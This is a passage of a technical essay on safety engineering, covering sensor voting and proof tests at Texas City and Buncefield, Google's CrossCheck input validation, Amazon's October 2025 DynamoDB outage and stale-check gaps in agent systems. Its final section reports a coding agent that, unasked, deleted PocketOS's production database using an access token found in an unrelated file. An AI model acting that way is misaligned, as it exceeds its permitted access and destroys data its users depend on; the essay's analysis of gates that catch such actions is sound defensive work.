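The designer must decide in advance what the safe state is, and the equipment should go there by itself when it loses power. For example, air pressure can hold the inlet valve open against a spring, so the valve closes if the air supply fails. At Texas City, a pump circulated liquid from the bottom of the tower through a furnace, whose tubes could overheat if the flow stopped. The operators kept the level high partly to prevent this. To reach a safe state, a shutdown system for the tower therefore has to cut off the furnace's fuel as well as the feed.

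The Texas City tower had no separate automatic shutdown system. Its second switch only sounded an alarm, so even if the switch had worked, an operator would have had to respond correctly. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board regards procedures as the least reliable kind of safeguard and recommended automatic controls. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* likewise emphasizes high-integrity systems that keep the fuel in the tank.

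IEC 61511 grades each safety function by how often it may fail when needed. A level 1 function may fail between one time in 10 and one in 100, a level 2 function between one in 100 and one in 1,000, and a level 3 function between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. The designer must show by calculation that the equipment reaches the required level.

### One out of two, or two out of three

A shutdown system can fail by missing a real emergency or by shutting the plant down for no reason, which is called a spurious trip. A spurious trip costs money and can be dangerous, because the plant then has to restart. Amoco, the previous owner of the Texas City refinery, had studied 15 years of its own operations and found that incidents were 10 times more likely during start-ups than during normal running.

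With two sensors, the designer can let either one trip the plant. This one-out-of-two arrangement misses an emergency only if both sensors have failed, but a false signal from either causes a spurious trip. With three sensors, the designer can require two to agree. Two-out-of-three voting still trips the plant in an emergency if one sensor has failed, and a false signal from one sensor does not cause a trip. For a single limit, it gives the same result as comparing the median of the three readings with that limit.

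To put numbers on this, suppose that each sensor has a 0.02 chance per year of a dangerous undetected failure, one that leaves it unable to trip without anyone knowing. Technicians test every sensor once a year and repair any that have failed. Let λ be the failure rate and T the time between tests. Just after a test the sensor works. The chance that it has failed then grows steadily to λT, or 0.02, just before the next test. An emergency can come at any time, so the chance that a single sensor fails to respond is the average over the year:

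λT / 2 = 0.01

One-out-of-two voting fails only if both sensors have failed. The average of (λt)² over the year is

(λT)² / 3 ≈ 0.00013

This is a little more than 0.01 squared, because both sensors are most likely to be dead at the same time of year, just before the test. Two-out-of-three voting fails if any two sensors have failed. Three sensors make three pairs, so the chance is three times as large:

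3 × (λT)² / 3 = (λT)² = 0.0004

Both results assume that the sensors fail independently. Suppose instead that 10% of failures have a common cause that disables all the sensors at once. However many sensors there are, this adds

0.1 × λT / 2 = 0.001

The table includes spurious trips, assuming that each sensor sends a false signal once in 10 years, that repairs take three days, and that 10% of false signals also have a common cause.

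| Arrangement | Missed emergencies, if independent | Missed emergencies, with 10% common cause | Spurious trips per year, with 10% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| One out of two | 0.00013 | 0.0011 | 0.19 |
| Two out of three | 0.0004 | 0.0013 | 0.01 |

If the sensors fail independently, one-out-of-two voting misses a third as many emergencies as two-out-of-three voting. When the sensors share a common cause of failure, the two schemes miss almost the same number, and two-out-of-three has far fewer spurious trips. Two-out-of-three is therefore attractive for plants that are expensive or dangerous to restart.

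The common cause accounts for about three-quarters of the missed emergencies under two-out-of-three voting. Adding more sensors of the same kind cannot bring the total below 0.001, but halving the common share to 5% brings it down to about 0.0009 with the existing three sensors. The money is therefore better spent on making the sensors different, for example by combining a float with a pressure gauge, and on giving them separate connections and maintenance.

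Separate instruments can be connected in ways that a diagram of them would not show. Three separate instruments did not prevent the accident at Texas City. The transmitter was wrongly calibrated, the alarm switch was worn and the sight glass was dirty. Technicians could not repair the instruments while the unit was running because the valves that isolated them from the tower leaked. BP replaced leaking valves during the shutdown but restarted the tower without repairing the transmitter or cleaning the sight glass. At Buncefield, the contractor that maintained the gauge had also installed the switch.

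Voting among sensors also doesn't make the other parts of the shutdown system more reliable. If the three sensors share one shut-off valve that fails as often as a single sensor, the chance of a missed emergency is about 0.011, and the valve accounts for nearly all of it.

### What a proof test has to prove

Every formula above includes the time between tests. Testing a single sensor every three months instead of every year cuts its chance of failing on demand from 0.01 to 0.0025. Over 10 years without a test, that chance averages about 0.09. Engineers call these checks proof tests because they check for faults that stay hidden until someone tries the equipment.

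The calculation assumes that the test finds every fault, but the tests of the disposal drum's alarm at Texas City did not. Technicians tested the alarm every six months, usually by pushing its float up with a rod, and it sounded. After the explosion, investigators found a hole in the float, which had filled with liquid and probably could no longer float. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the hole had probably formed before the accident. The manufacturer recommended testing the alarm by raising the liquid level around the float, which would have revealed the fault. If a yearly test finds only half of a sensor's possible faults and the rest stay hidden for 10 years, the sensor's average chance of failing on demand is about 0.055, more than five times the figure in the table.

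The calculation also assumes that the test leaves the equipment working. At Buncefield, someone left a switch disabled after a test. If this happens after one test in 20, it adds 0.05 to the switch's chance of failing on demand, five times as much as all its ordinary faults combined. More frequent testing doesn't reduce that figure, because every test is another chance to make the mistake. Reducing it requires a switch that cannot stay in the disabled position, or a second person who checks the switch after the test.

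A gate for an AI agent needs the same kind of test. Checking that the gate's software is running, or calling its decision function directly, is like pushing the float up with a rod. In a better test, the tester sets up a decoy database labeled "test" with simulated customer connections, then has an agent try to delete it. The tester should confirm that the decoy still exists, since a "blocked" message in the gate's log shows only what the gate decided. If the test needs a special mode that lets commands through, the mode should expire automatically, because someone will eventually forget to switch it off.

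## CrossCheck: validating what a network controller believes

A mass balance also works for network traffic, since data that enters a cable at one end should come out at the other. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test what a cloud provider's control software takes to be true about its network. The researchers, from Google, the University of California, Berkeley, and the Technion in Israel, report trying the system on Google's own long-distance network.

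### How a controller chooses paths

Google and other cloud providers connect their data centres with wide-area networks, in which routers pass data from one long-distance link to the next. A central program, the controller, recalculates the paths for this traffic every few minutes. It needs two inputs:

- Demand, a table whose entry D_ij gives the rate at which traffic enters the network at router i on its way to router j.
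- Topology, a map that shows which links are working and how much traffic each can carry.

Suppose a network controller believes that 60 units of traffic have to get from A to B. Its map shows a direct link that can carry 40 units and a detour that can carry 50, so it sends 40 units along the direct link and 20 along the detour. If the true demand is 120 and the traffic still splits two to one, the direct link receives 80 units and drops half of them, even though the controller calculated the split correctly from the demand it was given.

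Both inputs reach the controller through a chain of dozens of services and millions of lines of code, and a bug in any service can produce a false input. Servers at the edge of the network measure the demand. Programs in each region read the status of the routers' links and build regional topology maps, which another program joins into a global map.

Krentsel and colleagues studied the post-mortem reports on all major outages in a large cloud network between 2019 and 2024. The most common root cause, found in more than a third of the outages, was that the controller had received inputs that did not match the real network. In one case, a new release of the demand-measuring software left out part of the traffic. In another, a bug made routers send some status messages twice, with one copy wrongly showing that no packets had arrived, so the control software removed working links from its map.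 The study covers a single provider and does not give the number of outages. An older Google study of more than 100 outages did not find false inputs to be the leading cause, possibly because it also covered networks without a central controller, or because engineers have since fixed other common causes.

### A map with a third of the capacity missing

One of the outages began with an update to some of the regional programs that read link data from the routers. The update contained a race condition, a bug that appears only when events finish in an unlucky order. When the bug occurred, the programs built the regional maps before all their routers had answered, so the global map lacked roughly a third of the capacity that was actually available. The controller calculated the best possible paths for that map, but the map showed too little capacity for all the demand, which led to throttled traffic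 and congestion.

Krentsel and colleagues cite a Google incident report from February 2023 for this outage. IsDown's *Multiple services are being impacted globally within Google Cloud* (2023), a copy of a status notice with the same title, gives the date as 27 February and the duration as about an hour.

The controller checked the map before using it, but only against static rules, which don't take the network's current state into account. For example, the topology could not be empty, and neither could any region. The map passed because every region still had some capacity.

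Static checks are good at catching impossible inputs, such as a map with more routers than the company owns. But a network really can lose a third of its capacity, for example in an earthquake. A rule that rejected any map showing a sudden loss of more than 20% would have stopped this false map, but it would also reject a true map after a disaster, when an accurate map matters most. HAKUTO-R's software made a similar mistake when it rejected a real jump in altitude. The false map and the true one could be identical, so no rule that looks only at the map can distinguish them.

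Most methods for making networks reliable would not have helped in this outage, because they check outputs. *The Case for Validating Inputs in Software-Defined WANs* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) points out that testing and formal verification establish whether a system does the right thing given its inputs, which the controller did here. Backup copies of the controller would have calculated equally good paths from the same false map. Similarly, a reviewer who confirms that an agent's command will delete db-7f3 has checked the output but still doesn't know which database that is.

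### Evidence straight from the routers

CrossCheck collects data from the routers into its own database, bypassing the programs that build the controller's inputs. It uses three kinds of data:

- Link status. Each end of a link reports whether it detects a physical signal and whether it is exchanging regular test messages with the other end.
- Byte counters. Each router counts the data it sends and receives on every link, and CrossCheck reads the counters every 10 seconds.
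- Forwarding entries, the tables that tell a router where to send traffic next. By following them from router to router, CrossCheck works out which links each demand entry uses. It can then add up the load that the demand implies for every link.

The byte counters and test messages are separate from the inputs, but the programs that build the topology also use the physical link status. In five years of major outages, Krentsel and colleagues found no case in which two of the three kinds of data were wrong at once.

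CrossCheck is also small by design. Its collection software does none of the merging that went wrong in the outage, and its core repair and validation code is about 350 lines of Python. This leaves far fewer places for bugs than the millions of lines of code that produce the inputs.

On a healthy network, three conservation rules connect the counters, the forwarding entries and the demand. Krentsel and colleagues measured how closely each rule held over two weeks:

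| Rule | What should be equal | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|
| Link | Data sent at one end and received at the other | Under 4% on 95% of links |
| Router | Total data in and total data out | Under 0.21% at 95% of routers |
| Path | Load implied by the demand and load on the counters | Under 5.6% on 75% of links, under 15.3% on 95% |

The router rule is the most exact because a single machine makes all the measurements. The path rule is the loosest, mainly because paths can change while CrossCheck is collecting the data. The two ends of a link also agreed 99.98% of the time on whether it was working.

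### Repairing the counters by vote

If the demand implies a load of 120 on a link and the counters show 80, either could be wrong. CrossCheck therefore works out the most credible load for every link before it judges the demand. It has five estimates for a link from router X to router Y. Two come from the counters at X and Y, one from the demand, and two from applying the router rule at X and at Y.

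In the paper's example of the router rule, links bring 100, 40 and 60 units into X, and two other links carry 50 and 70 units away. The rest has to leave on the link to Y:

(100 + 40 + 60) − (50 + 70) = 80

The link should therefore carry 80 units, whatever its own counters show.

The neighbouring links have unreliable figures too. Each of the five has two counters and a load implied by the demand, so choosing one figure per link gives 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations at X alone. CrossCheck tries 20 random combinations and keeps the most common result, treating values within 5% of each other as the same. The share of the 20 that gave this result becomes its weight in the final vote, where the two counters and the load implied by the demand each have a weight of 1.

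To see how the vote works, suppose both counters on the link have failed and read zero, and a few faulty counters nearby spoil some of the rounds:

| Estimate | Load | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Counter at X | 0 | 1 |
| Counter at Y | 0 | 1 |
| Implied by the demand | 82 | 1 |
| Router rule at X | 80 | 0.9 |
| Router rule at Y | 79 | 0.8 |

The zeros have a combined weight of 2. The other three estimates are within 5% of each other and have a combined weight of 2.7, so CrossCheck settles on a load of about 80.

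The demand gets a vote even though it is the input under test, because without that vote the zeros would win by 2 to 1.7 and the repaired load would then count as evidence against a correct demand. The demand figures come from servers, so a bug in the routers' counters doesn't affect them. Where the counters work, a false demand has little influence, because the two counters on a link can outvote it by themselves.

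Krentsel and colleagues measured the benefit of repair on data from GÉANT, a European research network with 22 routers, after making 30% of the counters faulty. Without repair, CrossCheck rejected more than 90% of correct demands. A single round of repair that left out the demand's vote barely helped. Adding the vote reduced false alarms the most, and the full procedure brought them below 2%.

CrossCheck finalises the link loads one at a time. It fixes the load of the link whose winning estimate has the greatest weight, then repeats the whole calculation with that value fixed, until every link has a final load. The order matters when several neighbouring routers have the same bug, because their faulty counters can support each other. Links at the edge of the affected area are easier to settle, and their loads then help to correct the links further in.

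### Separating a false demand from a faulty counter

After the repair, CrossCheck calculates a residual for each link, the difference between the load implied by the demand and the repaired load. One large residual is weak evidence of a false demand, because a faulty router can also produce large residuals, though only on the links around it. A false demand entry affects every link along that traffic's path, and a bug in the demand software usually affects many entries. Large residuals across the network therefore suggest a false demand, while a local cluster suggests faulty router data.

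CrossCheck turns this into a decision with two limits. A link counts as a match if its residual is within τ, and CrossCheck accepts the demand if the share of matching links is above Γ. For the network in the trial, the values were

τ = 5.588% and Γ = 71.4%

so on a network of 1,000 links, at least 715 have to match.

Krentsel and colleagues calibrated τ and Γ over two weeks in which operators had reason to believe that the inputs were correct. They set τ so that 75% of the differences measured in that period fell within it. They then calculated the share of matching links for each interval and set Γ just below the lowest share.

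This fits the limits to the network's ordinary noise, but their accuracy depends on the calibration period. If the calibration data includes a false demand, Γ may be so low that CrossCheck accepts similar errors later. If the two weeks are unusually quiet, Γ may be too high, and the first day of heavy rerouting could trigger a false alarm.

The designers prioritized avoiding false alarms because the inputs are nearly always correct. A check that runs every five minutes and wrongly rejects 1% of good inputs would raise about three false alarms a day, and operators would soon ignore it.

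As a result, small errors can pass. In the paper's example of a typical network, a single demand entry affects about 20 links. If 750 of 1,000 links normally match, 36 more have to fail before CrossCheck rejects the demand, so one false entry is not enough. This is acceptable for routing, where one wrong entry among thousands will rarely cause an outage. It would be a poor rule for an AI agent about to delete the database db-7f3, because the agent could be right about 95% of the databases in the account and still be wrong about that one.

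CrossCheck's topology test is a better model for that case because it judges each link separately. It goes by the majority of five signals: the physical status at each end, the test messages at each end, and whether the repaired load is above zero. If most of them show that a link is working but the controller's map leaves it out, the map is wrong about that link, even if the rest is accurate. Krentsel and colleagues report that this test detected every false topology in their outage records.

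### Four weeks in shadow mode

Google's network is too important for a research prototype to control, so Krentsel and colleagues tested CrossCheck in a shadow deployment, where it processed live data but its decisions had no effect. They connected it to a copy of the controller's database, and for four weeks it checked real inputs against real router data.

When CrossCheck moved from the laboratory to the live network, the team found two mistakes in its model. The loads it calculated from demand were consistently 2% too low, because some routers also count the bytes in packet headers, which hold addressing information. It also left out traffic that leaves a data centre, turns round at the first router and goes back in. The team corrected both mistakes, but such errors could have made CrossCheck reject good inputs if it had been blocking inputs from the start.

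During the trial, a new software release made the copied database count all demand twice. The share of matching links dropped steeply, and CrossCheck flagged the input, although the existing static checks had not. Staff took most of three days to notice the error on their own and undo the release. The false figures went to some capacity-planning systems but not to the live controller, so they did not cause an outage.

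CrossCheck raised no false alarms in the four weeks. This is encouraging but doesn't rule out a fair number over a year. If false alarms came at random at an average of three every four weeks, there would still be a 5% chance of none in a four-week trial. The evidence on missed detections is weaker. The only known false input was a doubling of the demand, which is easy to detect because it produces a large residual on nearly every link. A subtler error could have passed unnoticed.

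Krentsel and colleagues also ran CrossCheck on stored data from before another outage. A service that takes faulty links out of use had received false health data and removed every link at a healthy router. CrossCheck detected that the links were working, so it could have prevented the outage if it had been in control.

A run takes about 10 seconds, of which the repair takes 9.1. CrossCheck can run while the controller calculates new paths, so the verdict is ready before any path changes. A long delay between the check and the change would make the verdict less reliable, as happened with a different check in Amazon's October 2025 outage.

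### Simulated errors

The simulations covered errors that the trial did not. Krentsel and colleagues took 2,000 snapshots of real demand, paths and topology from the same network, generated counter readings with realistic noise, and then altered the data.

When traffic was removed from the demand, CrossCheck detected 74% of errors that amounted to 2–3% of the total and all errors of 5% or more. A harder test, meant to resemble stale data, made some entries too high and others too low, so that the total stayed about the same. CrossCheck did only slightly worse on the large network. On Abilene, a research network with 12 routers, it caught nearly 90% of errors that amounted to 10% of the demand, and missed the others because errors in opposite directions often cancelled out on shared links.

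CrossCheck also tolerated a lot of bad router data. On the large network, it raised no false alarms with up to 30% of the counters set to zero. The limit was about 25% in a wider set of tests, which included wrongly scaled readings and bugs that affected every counter on a router. But false alarms began when more than 4% of routers reported no forwarding entries.

Larger networks give better results because they provide more links to compare. If each link matches independently with probability p when the demand is correct, the chance of a false alarm on n links is at most

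e^(−nD), where D = Γ ln(Γ/p) + (1 − Γ) ln((1 − Γ)/(1 − p))

With p = 0.75 and Γ = 0.6, D is about 0.054. This limits the false-alarm rate to 5% for Abilene's 54 links, 0.2% for GÉANT's 116 and practically zero for 1,000. With the stricter Γ of 71.4% from the live trial, D drops to about 0.0034, and the limit is about 3% even for 1,000 links. The formula also assumes that links are independent, but neighbouring links carry much of the same traffic. The trial is therefore better evidence of a low false-alarm rate than the formula.

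### Errors that balance

A false demand can satisfy every conservation rule. Suppose A sends 100 units to D and B sends 100 units to E, all through one router. If a bug swaps the destinations, the demand has A sending to E and B sending to D. This false demand still implies 100 units on every link, so every residual is zero. The paper's typical network has 10,000 demand entries but fewer than 1,000 links, so many different demands imply the same loads. A bug that confuses two destinations could balance in this way, but bugs that omit or double-count traffic do not.

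A common-mode failure of the counters would instead make CrossCheck reject a correct demand. If a bug halved every counter in the network, the link and router rules would still hold, but the counters would outvote the demand everywhere. The extra header bytes were a mild example of such a shared error. Operators reduce this risk by buying routers from several manufacturers and updating their software in stages.

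Some inputs describe what people intend, which measurements cannot confirm. For example, operators "drain" a router (tell the controller to avoid it) when it is faulty or due for maintenance. A drained router may work perfectly, so evidence that it can carry traffic doesn't show that the drain is a mistake. Krentsel and colleagues (2024) suggest attaching a reason to each drain, because software can test a reason such as "the connection to the neighbouring router is failing". Attaching reasons would also help with an AI agent. If the agent asks to "delete db-7f3 because nothing has connected to it since March", the gate can check that claim against the connection records, whereas "delete db-7f3" alone gives it little to test.

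The trial also left open what should happen after CrossCheck rejects an input. The 2024 paper proposes either reusing the last accepted input or alerting an engineer, and leaves the choice to the operator. Reusing the last accepted input is reasonable for a few minutes, but the doubled demand lasted for most of three days, and by then the controller would be planning for outdated traffic. In their slides for a May 2026 conference, Krentsel and colleagues still reported only the shadow deployment, so how well CrossCheck works when it can block inputs remains unknown.

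They expect the approach to work for other systems with overlapping measurements, such as power grids and heating in buildings, but someone has to find the right rules for each. Software could try to learn the rules from past data, but the 2024 paper warns that it would also learn coincidences. If all the routers at a site are drained throughout the learning period, their counters all stay at zero, and the software may conclude that they must always be equal. That rule would fail once the routers went back into service.

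Some database records should match in the same way as the two ends of a link, although databases have no law of conservation. If the application servers have 340 connections open to db-7f3, db-7f3 should show 340 connections from them. A gate that collects both counts itself can detect when one is missing or out of date.

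## Amazon's October 2025 outage: a check that was out of date when the action ran

CrossCheck checks the inputs just before the network controller changes any path, so they have little time to change before it acts. On 19 October 2025, a program at Amazon confirmed that its settings were the newest, was delayed for a long time, and applied them after newer ones had gone live. The resulting outage lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

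### How an old plan replaced a new one

DynamoDB is a database service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Programs find it through DNS, which turns a service's name into the numeric addresses of machines that can answer. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two components that keep these addresses current. The Planner monitors the machines' health and capacity and regularly writes a new plan listing the machines for each name. The Enactor applies the plans. Three copies of it run independently in different zones, so updates continue if one fails.

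On the night of the outage, two Enactors, called A and B here, interfered with each other:

1. A checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied. It was, so A began to update the names one by one.
2. A met unusually long delays and had to retry several names.
3. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans. B picked up one of them and quickly applied it to every name.
4. B then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
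5. At about the same time, A reached DynamoDB's main name for the Northern Virginia region and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It did not repeat the check from step 1.
6. The clean-up deleted A's plan because of its age. The plan was now live, so the name lost all its addresses.

Each replacement was a transaction, so no name ever had parts of two plans. But a transaction can install an old plan just as easily as a new one. The clean-up also wrongly assumed that nothing was using a plan if it was old. Checking the live records would have shown that the old plan was in use.

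Programs could not connect to DynamoDB from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from applying further plans, so engineers had to repair it by hand. They found the cause within 50 minutes and restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m.

### How the outage spread

EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, took until the next afternoon to recover. Its management software holds a lease on each physical machine, a claim that expires unless the software renews it every few minutes. Renewal depended on DynamoDB, so the leases ran out while it was down. Virtual servers already running continued to work, but EC2 could not start new ones on a machine without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, so many machines needed leases at once that the attempts to restore them timed out and queued up again. Engineers had no established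 procedure for this. They limited incoming work, restarted parts of the software and had all the leases back by 5:28 a.m.

New virtual servers then started before their network settings had reached them. The health checks for AWS's load balancers, which spread requests across servers, failed on working equipment and took it out of service. The equipment came back when the next check passed, and this cycle repeated until engineers switched off automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. Customers also had trouble opening support cases. AWS had designed its support site to bypass an account-data system if that system failed, but the system returned invalid answers instead, and the site locked out legitimate users. The outage also disrupted the messaging app Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

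AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. It promised to fix the timing flaw and add protections against incorrect plans before switching them back on, but did not say how. It also decided to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks, and to test the recovery of EC2's leases at scale.

### How quickly a belief expires

Security researchers call this kind of flaw a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. A program checks a condition and acts on it later, and the condition can change in between. If the state changes at random, on average once in T minutes, and the action follows the check by d minutes, the chance that the belief has expired is

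1 − e^(−d/T)

| Delay between check and action | State changes once an hour | State changes once a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.14% | 0.006% |
| 5 minutes | 8% | 0.35% |
| 30 minutes | 39% | 2% |
| 2 hours | 86% | 8% |

If the delay d between the check and the action is short compared with the average time T between state changes, the chance that the check is out of date when the action runs is roughly d/T. When the state changes once an hour on average, the action has to run within 3.6 seconds of the check to keep that chance below 0.1%.

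An action that relies on many facts is riskier, because any of them can change. With 20 independent facts that each change once a week, the chance that at least one has changed after half an hour is about 6%. But many changes are harmless. If only one in ten changes matters to the action, T is effectively ten times longer.

The formula assumes that changes arrive at a steady average rate. In practice they cluster, because teams release software during working hours and several people may change the same system during an incident. A rate measured in a quiet week will therefore be too low when an agent is helping with an emergency.

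### Reading again, or making the write conditional

The simplest remedy is to repeat the check immediately before acting. Zheng and colleagues tested agents while 16 programs changed records at random times. Agents that wrote without checking made unsafe writes in up to 66% of attempts. When the software read the record again just before writing, that rate fell to 0.2% or less. The gap between that second read and the write still matters, because the check failed whenever the researchers forced a change during it.

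Reading again also helps only if the answer is current. Kubernetes, a system for running applications on groups of machines, gives each stored object a version number that rises with every change. According to the documentation for its programming interface, a request that names no version returns the most recent data, while one that asks for version "0" may return data of any age. Controllers, the programs that manage a Kubernetes cluster, work from cached copies that can be out of date. A release described by Kubernetes (2026) lets four controllers check how recent their cache is before they act. According to Kubernetes' design proposal, *KEP-5647*, a controller can then wait until the cache includes its own earlier changes.

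A conditional write closes the gap by combining the check and the change in one step. In Kubernetes it works like this:

1. The client reads an object and notes its version, say 10245.
2. It sends the changed object back with that version attached.
3. The server compares 10245 with the object's current version.
4. If they match, the server saves the change. If not, it returns a "409 Conflict" error and leaves the object alone.

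A client can also make a write conditional on the contents, such as "only if this field is still 'test'", so that unrelated changes don't block the write. DynamoDB customers can make conditional writes. If each DNS update had included the condition "only if the live plan is older than this one", A's late update would have failed.

The condition has to cover everything that makes the action safe, and Kubernetes cannot change several objects in one transaction. Zheng and colleagues tested a similar case, where one program deletes a file while another starts to use it. A condition on the file's own record stopped none of the unsafe deletions. Adding a search for current users caught those already on record but missed all 100 that were still registering. The unsafe deletions stopped only when both programs had to lock the file's record first, which added about 0.2 milliseconds to a 2-millisecond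 operation. A gate could similarly block new connections to db-7f3, count the existing ones, and only then delete it.

### Leases and fencing tokens

A lease keeps other programs from changing something while its holder works on it. Kubernetes' *Leases* shows that a lease record can be as simple as the holder's name, the time of the last renewal and a duration. If the holder crashes, the lease runs out and another program takes over.

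A lease can fail to prevent conflicts simply because its holder is slow. Suppose agent A takes a ten-minute lease on db-7f3, deliberates for twelve minutes and then sends its command. By then agent B may hold the lease, so both could be acting on the database. pkg.go.dev's *leaderelection* (2024), the documentation for a Kubernetes library that picks one leader from a group of programs, warns that the library does not guarantee that only one program is acting as leader.

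Fencing tokens prevent the late command from taking effect. Each new lease comes with a higher number, such as 7 for A and 8 for B, and every command carries its sender's number. The database records the highest number it has received and rejects any command with a lower one, so A's command fails once B has sent one. A's command still succeeds if it arrives first, so B should register its number before it reads anything. This works only if the system receiving the commands compares the numbers. Amazon's plans already came in numbered order or something close to it, but nothing compared them at the moment of the update.

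### Refusing saved infrastructure plans

HashiCorp's Terraform tool changes cloud infrastructure in two steps. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* says the first step reads the real servers, databases and other objects, compares them with the configuration the team wants, and lists the necessary changes. The team can save and review this plan. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* says the second step carries out a saved plan without asking for confirmation, even if the plan deletes something.

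The plan may be days old by then, so Terraform first checks whether its own record of the infrastructure has changed since the plan was made. Every new version of the record gets a higher serial number, and a saved plan contains the number it was based on. An answer on HashiCorp's forum, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, explains that Terraform rejects the plan unless that number matches the record's current one. According to HashiCorp's *Run modes and options*, the company's hosted version of Terraform discards a saved plan as soon as the record changes.

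This check can reject a good plan when Terraform's record has changed but the infrastructure has not, according to another forum answer, *Showing what has changed on stale plan*. It can also accept a bad plan, because changing something directly in the cloud provider's console doesn't update Terraform's record. HashiCorp therefore recommends that teams who skip manual approval prevent all changes outside Terraform. Where that is impractical, a gate can generate a fresh plan just before execution and continue only if it matches the approved one. The fresh plan has to read the real objects, so the gate must not allow the option that skips this step to save time.

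### Why language-model agents widen the gap

Any program that checks before it acts has a gap between the two, but an agent's can be much longer. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 office, banking and travel tasks and found that 56 involved reading something and later acting as if it had not changed. In one set of tasks, an average of 1.7 seconds passed between the read and the action. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that reason for minutes and read whole code repositories or server lists before acting, so they rely on more facts for longer. In coding, an edit addressed by line number can land in the wrong place if lines have been added or removed since the agent read the file.

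Old readings also stay in the agent's context, the text it works from, and nothing updates them. *STT-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which conditions change during the task, found that acting on an outdated state was a dominant cause of failure. One agent kept retrying a route that had become blocked. Noticing the change may not be enough, since *STALE* (2026) found that models could recognise a memory as outdated and still fail to apply the new information.

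Notes passed between agents can make this worse. In *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026), small models received notes from earlier work that included a superseded conclusion. When the notes contained 32 copies of it, at least 94% of the models' wrong actions followed it. For one model, those copies reduced accuracy by 15 percentage points compared with omitting the conclusion, while neutral notes of the same length did no harm. These results suggest that removing outdated conclusions before a handover would help, though larger models may be less easily misled.

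Fresh reasoning helps only when the agent has already observed the relevant change. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had two small models move files whose locks kept changing. The models learned which lock had changed but had to work out whether it was now open or closed. Reasoning reduced the number of forbidden moves, mostly because of what the models wrote just before each action rather than earlier notes kept in the prompt. When a later event made an old note wrong, models that did not reason afresh responded little to the event. Giving the models an accurate table of the locks did not have the same effect as reasoning.

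### Defences tested on agents

Lilienthal and Hong combined the check and the action into a single tool, which cut the gap between them from 1.7 seconds to 0.07. Ordinary code must then evaluate the result of the check, because the model no longer receives it before the action runs. Their other defences were less effective. Rewriting the user's instructions reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53, and an automatic monitor detected 14% of the vulnerable sequences that the agent produced.

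Some conflicts appear only after the action. Lyu and colleagues recorded two agents working on a Kubernetes cluster after a faulty release. Agent A listed the services running the bad software version so it could repair them. At 4.5 seconds, agent B read the version of one of these services, and at 6.1 seconds it created a trial copy with the same version. Agent A repaired the original at 8.2 seconds. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy still had the bad version and was due to receive customer traffic later. A conditional write would not have stopped agent B, because its belief about the original was still true when it acted.

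Lyu and colleagues' software handles this by notifying an agent when something it has read changes, even if the agent has already acted. The agent decides whether the change matters and repairs its work, which in B's case takes one command. On ten sets of conflicting tasks, this was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after another, with success rates within 5%. Conventional locking was only 1.04 times as fast because agents kept blocking each other. Agents without coordination succeeded in 13% of trials.

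The method is unsuitable as the only protection for a dangerous action, because it relies on the agent's judgement, and in 5% of trials one inexpensive model misjudged whether a notification mattered. Some actions, such as payments, can't be undone afterwards, so Lyu and colleagues' software holds them until every agent earlier in a fixed order has finished.

When a gate does block an action, its error message affects what the agent does next. Zheng and colleagues blocked unsafe writes by four small models and varied the explanation:

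| What the agent received after the block | Agents that tried the unsafe write again |
|---|---|
| "The version changed", with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| "The version changed", with the current record | 26.6% |
| "A precondition failed", with the current record | 5.2% |
| The specific condition that failed and its current value | 1.6% |

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) uses a similar approach for agents that edit the same code. When its software rejects an edit, it returns the file's current text, the changes since the agent last read it, and a list of other files about which the agent's information is out of date. It also briefly reserves the file for that agent, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's edits.

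## PocketOS: a coding agent deletes a production database

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Unlike Amazon's program, which checked its settings but then acted too late, the agent appears to have acted without checking at all.

### A single request

PocketOS kept its database on a volume, a virtual disk rented from the hosting company Railway. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence of events:

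1. The agent was working in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes, and found credentials that did not match.
2. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a delete request containing the token and a volume identifier beginning 3d2c42fb. The request did not name an environment, such as staging or production.
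5. Railway's software deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, and the backups stored on it went too. The whole operation took nine seconds.

Railway agrees about the command. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says its programming interface (API) handled the request as it would one from any deployment script.

### How long the outage lasted and what came back

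Crane posted the account on Saturday 25 April and said the deletion happened the previous afternoon, Friday 24 April. Sunday was therefore two days after the incident, not one, as ABC News reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

When Crane wrote about the incident, Railway had gone 30 hours without saying whether it could recover the data, but PocketOS had already restored a three-month-old backup and its customers were working again without their recent bookings. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) misleadingly describes this as a 30-hour outage, as other accounts often do. Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild the missing records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

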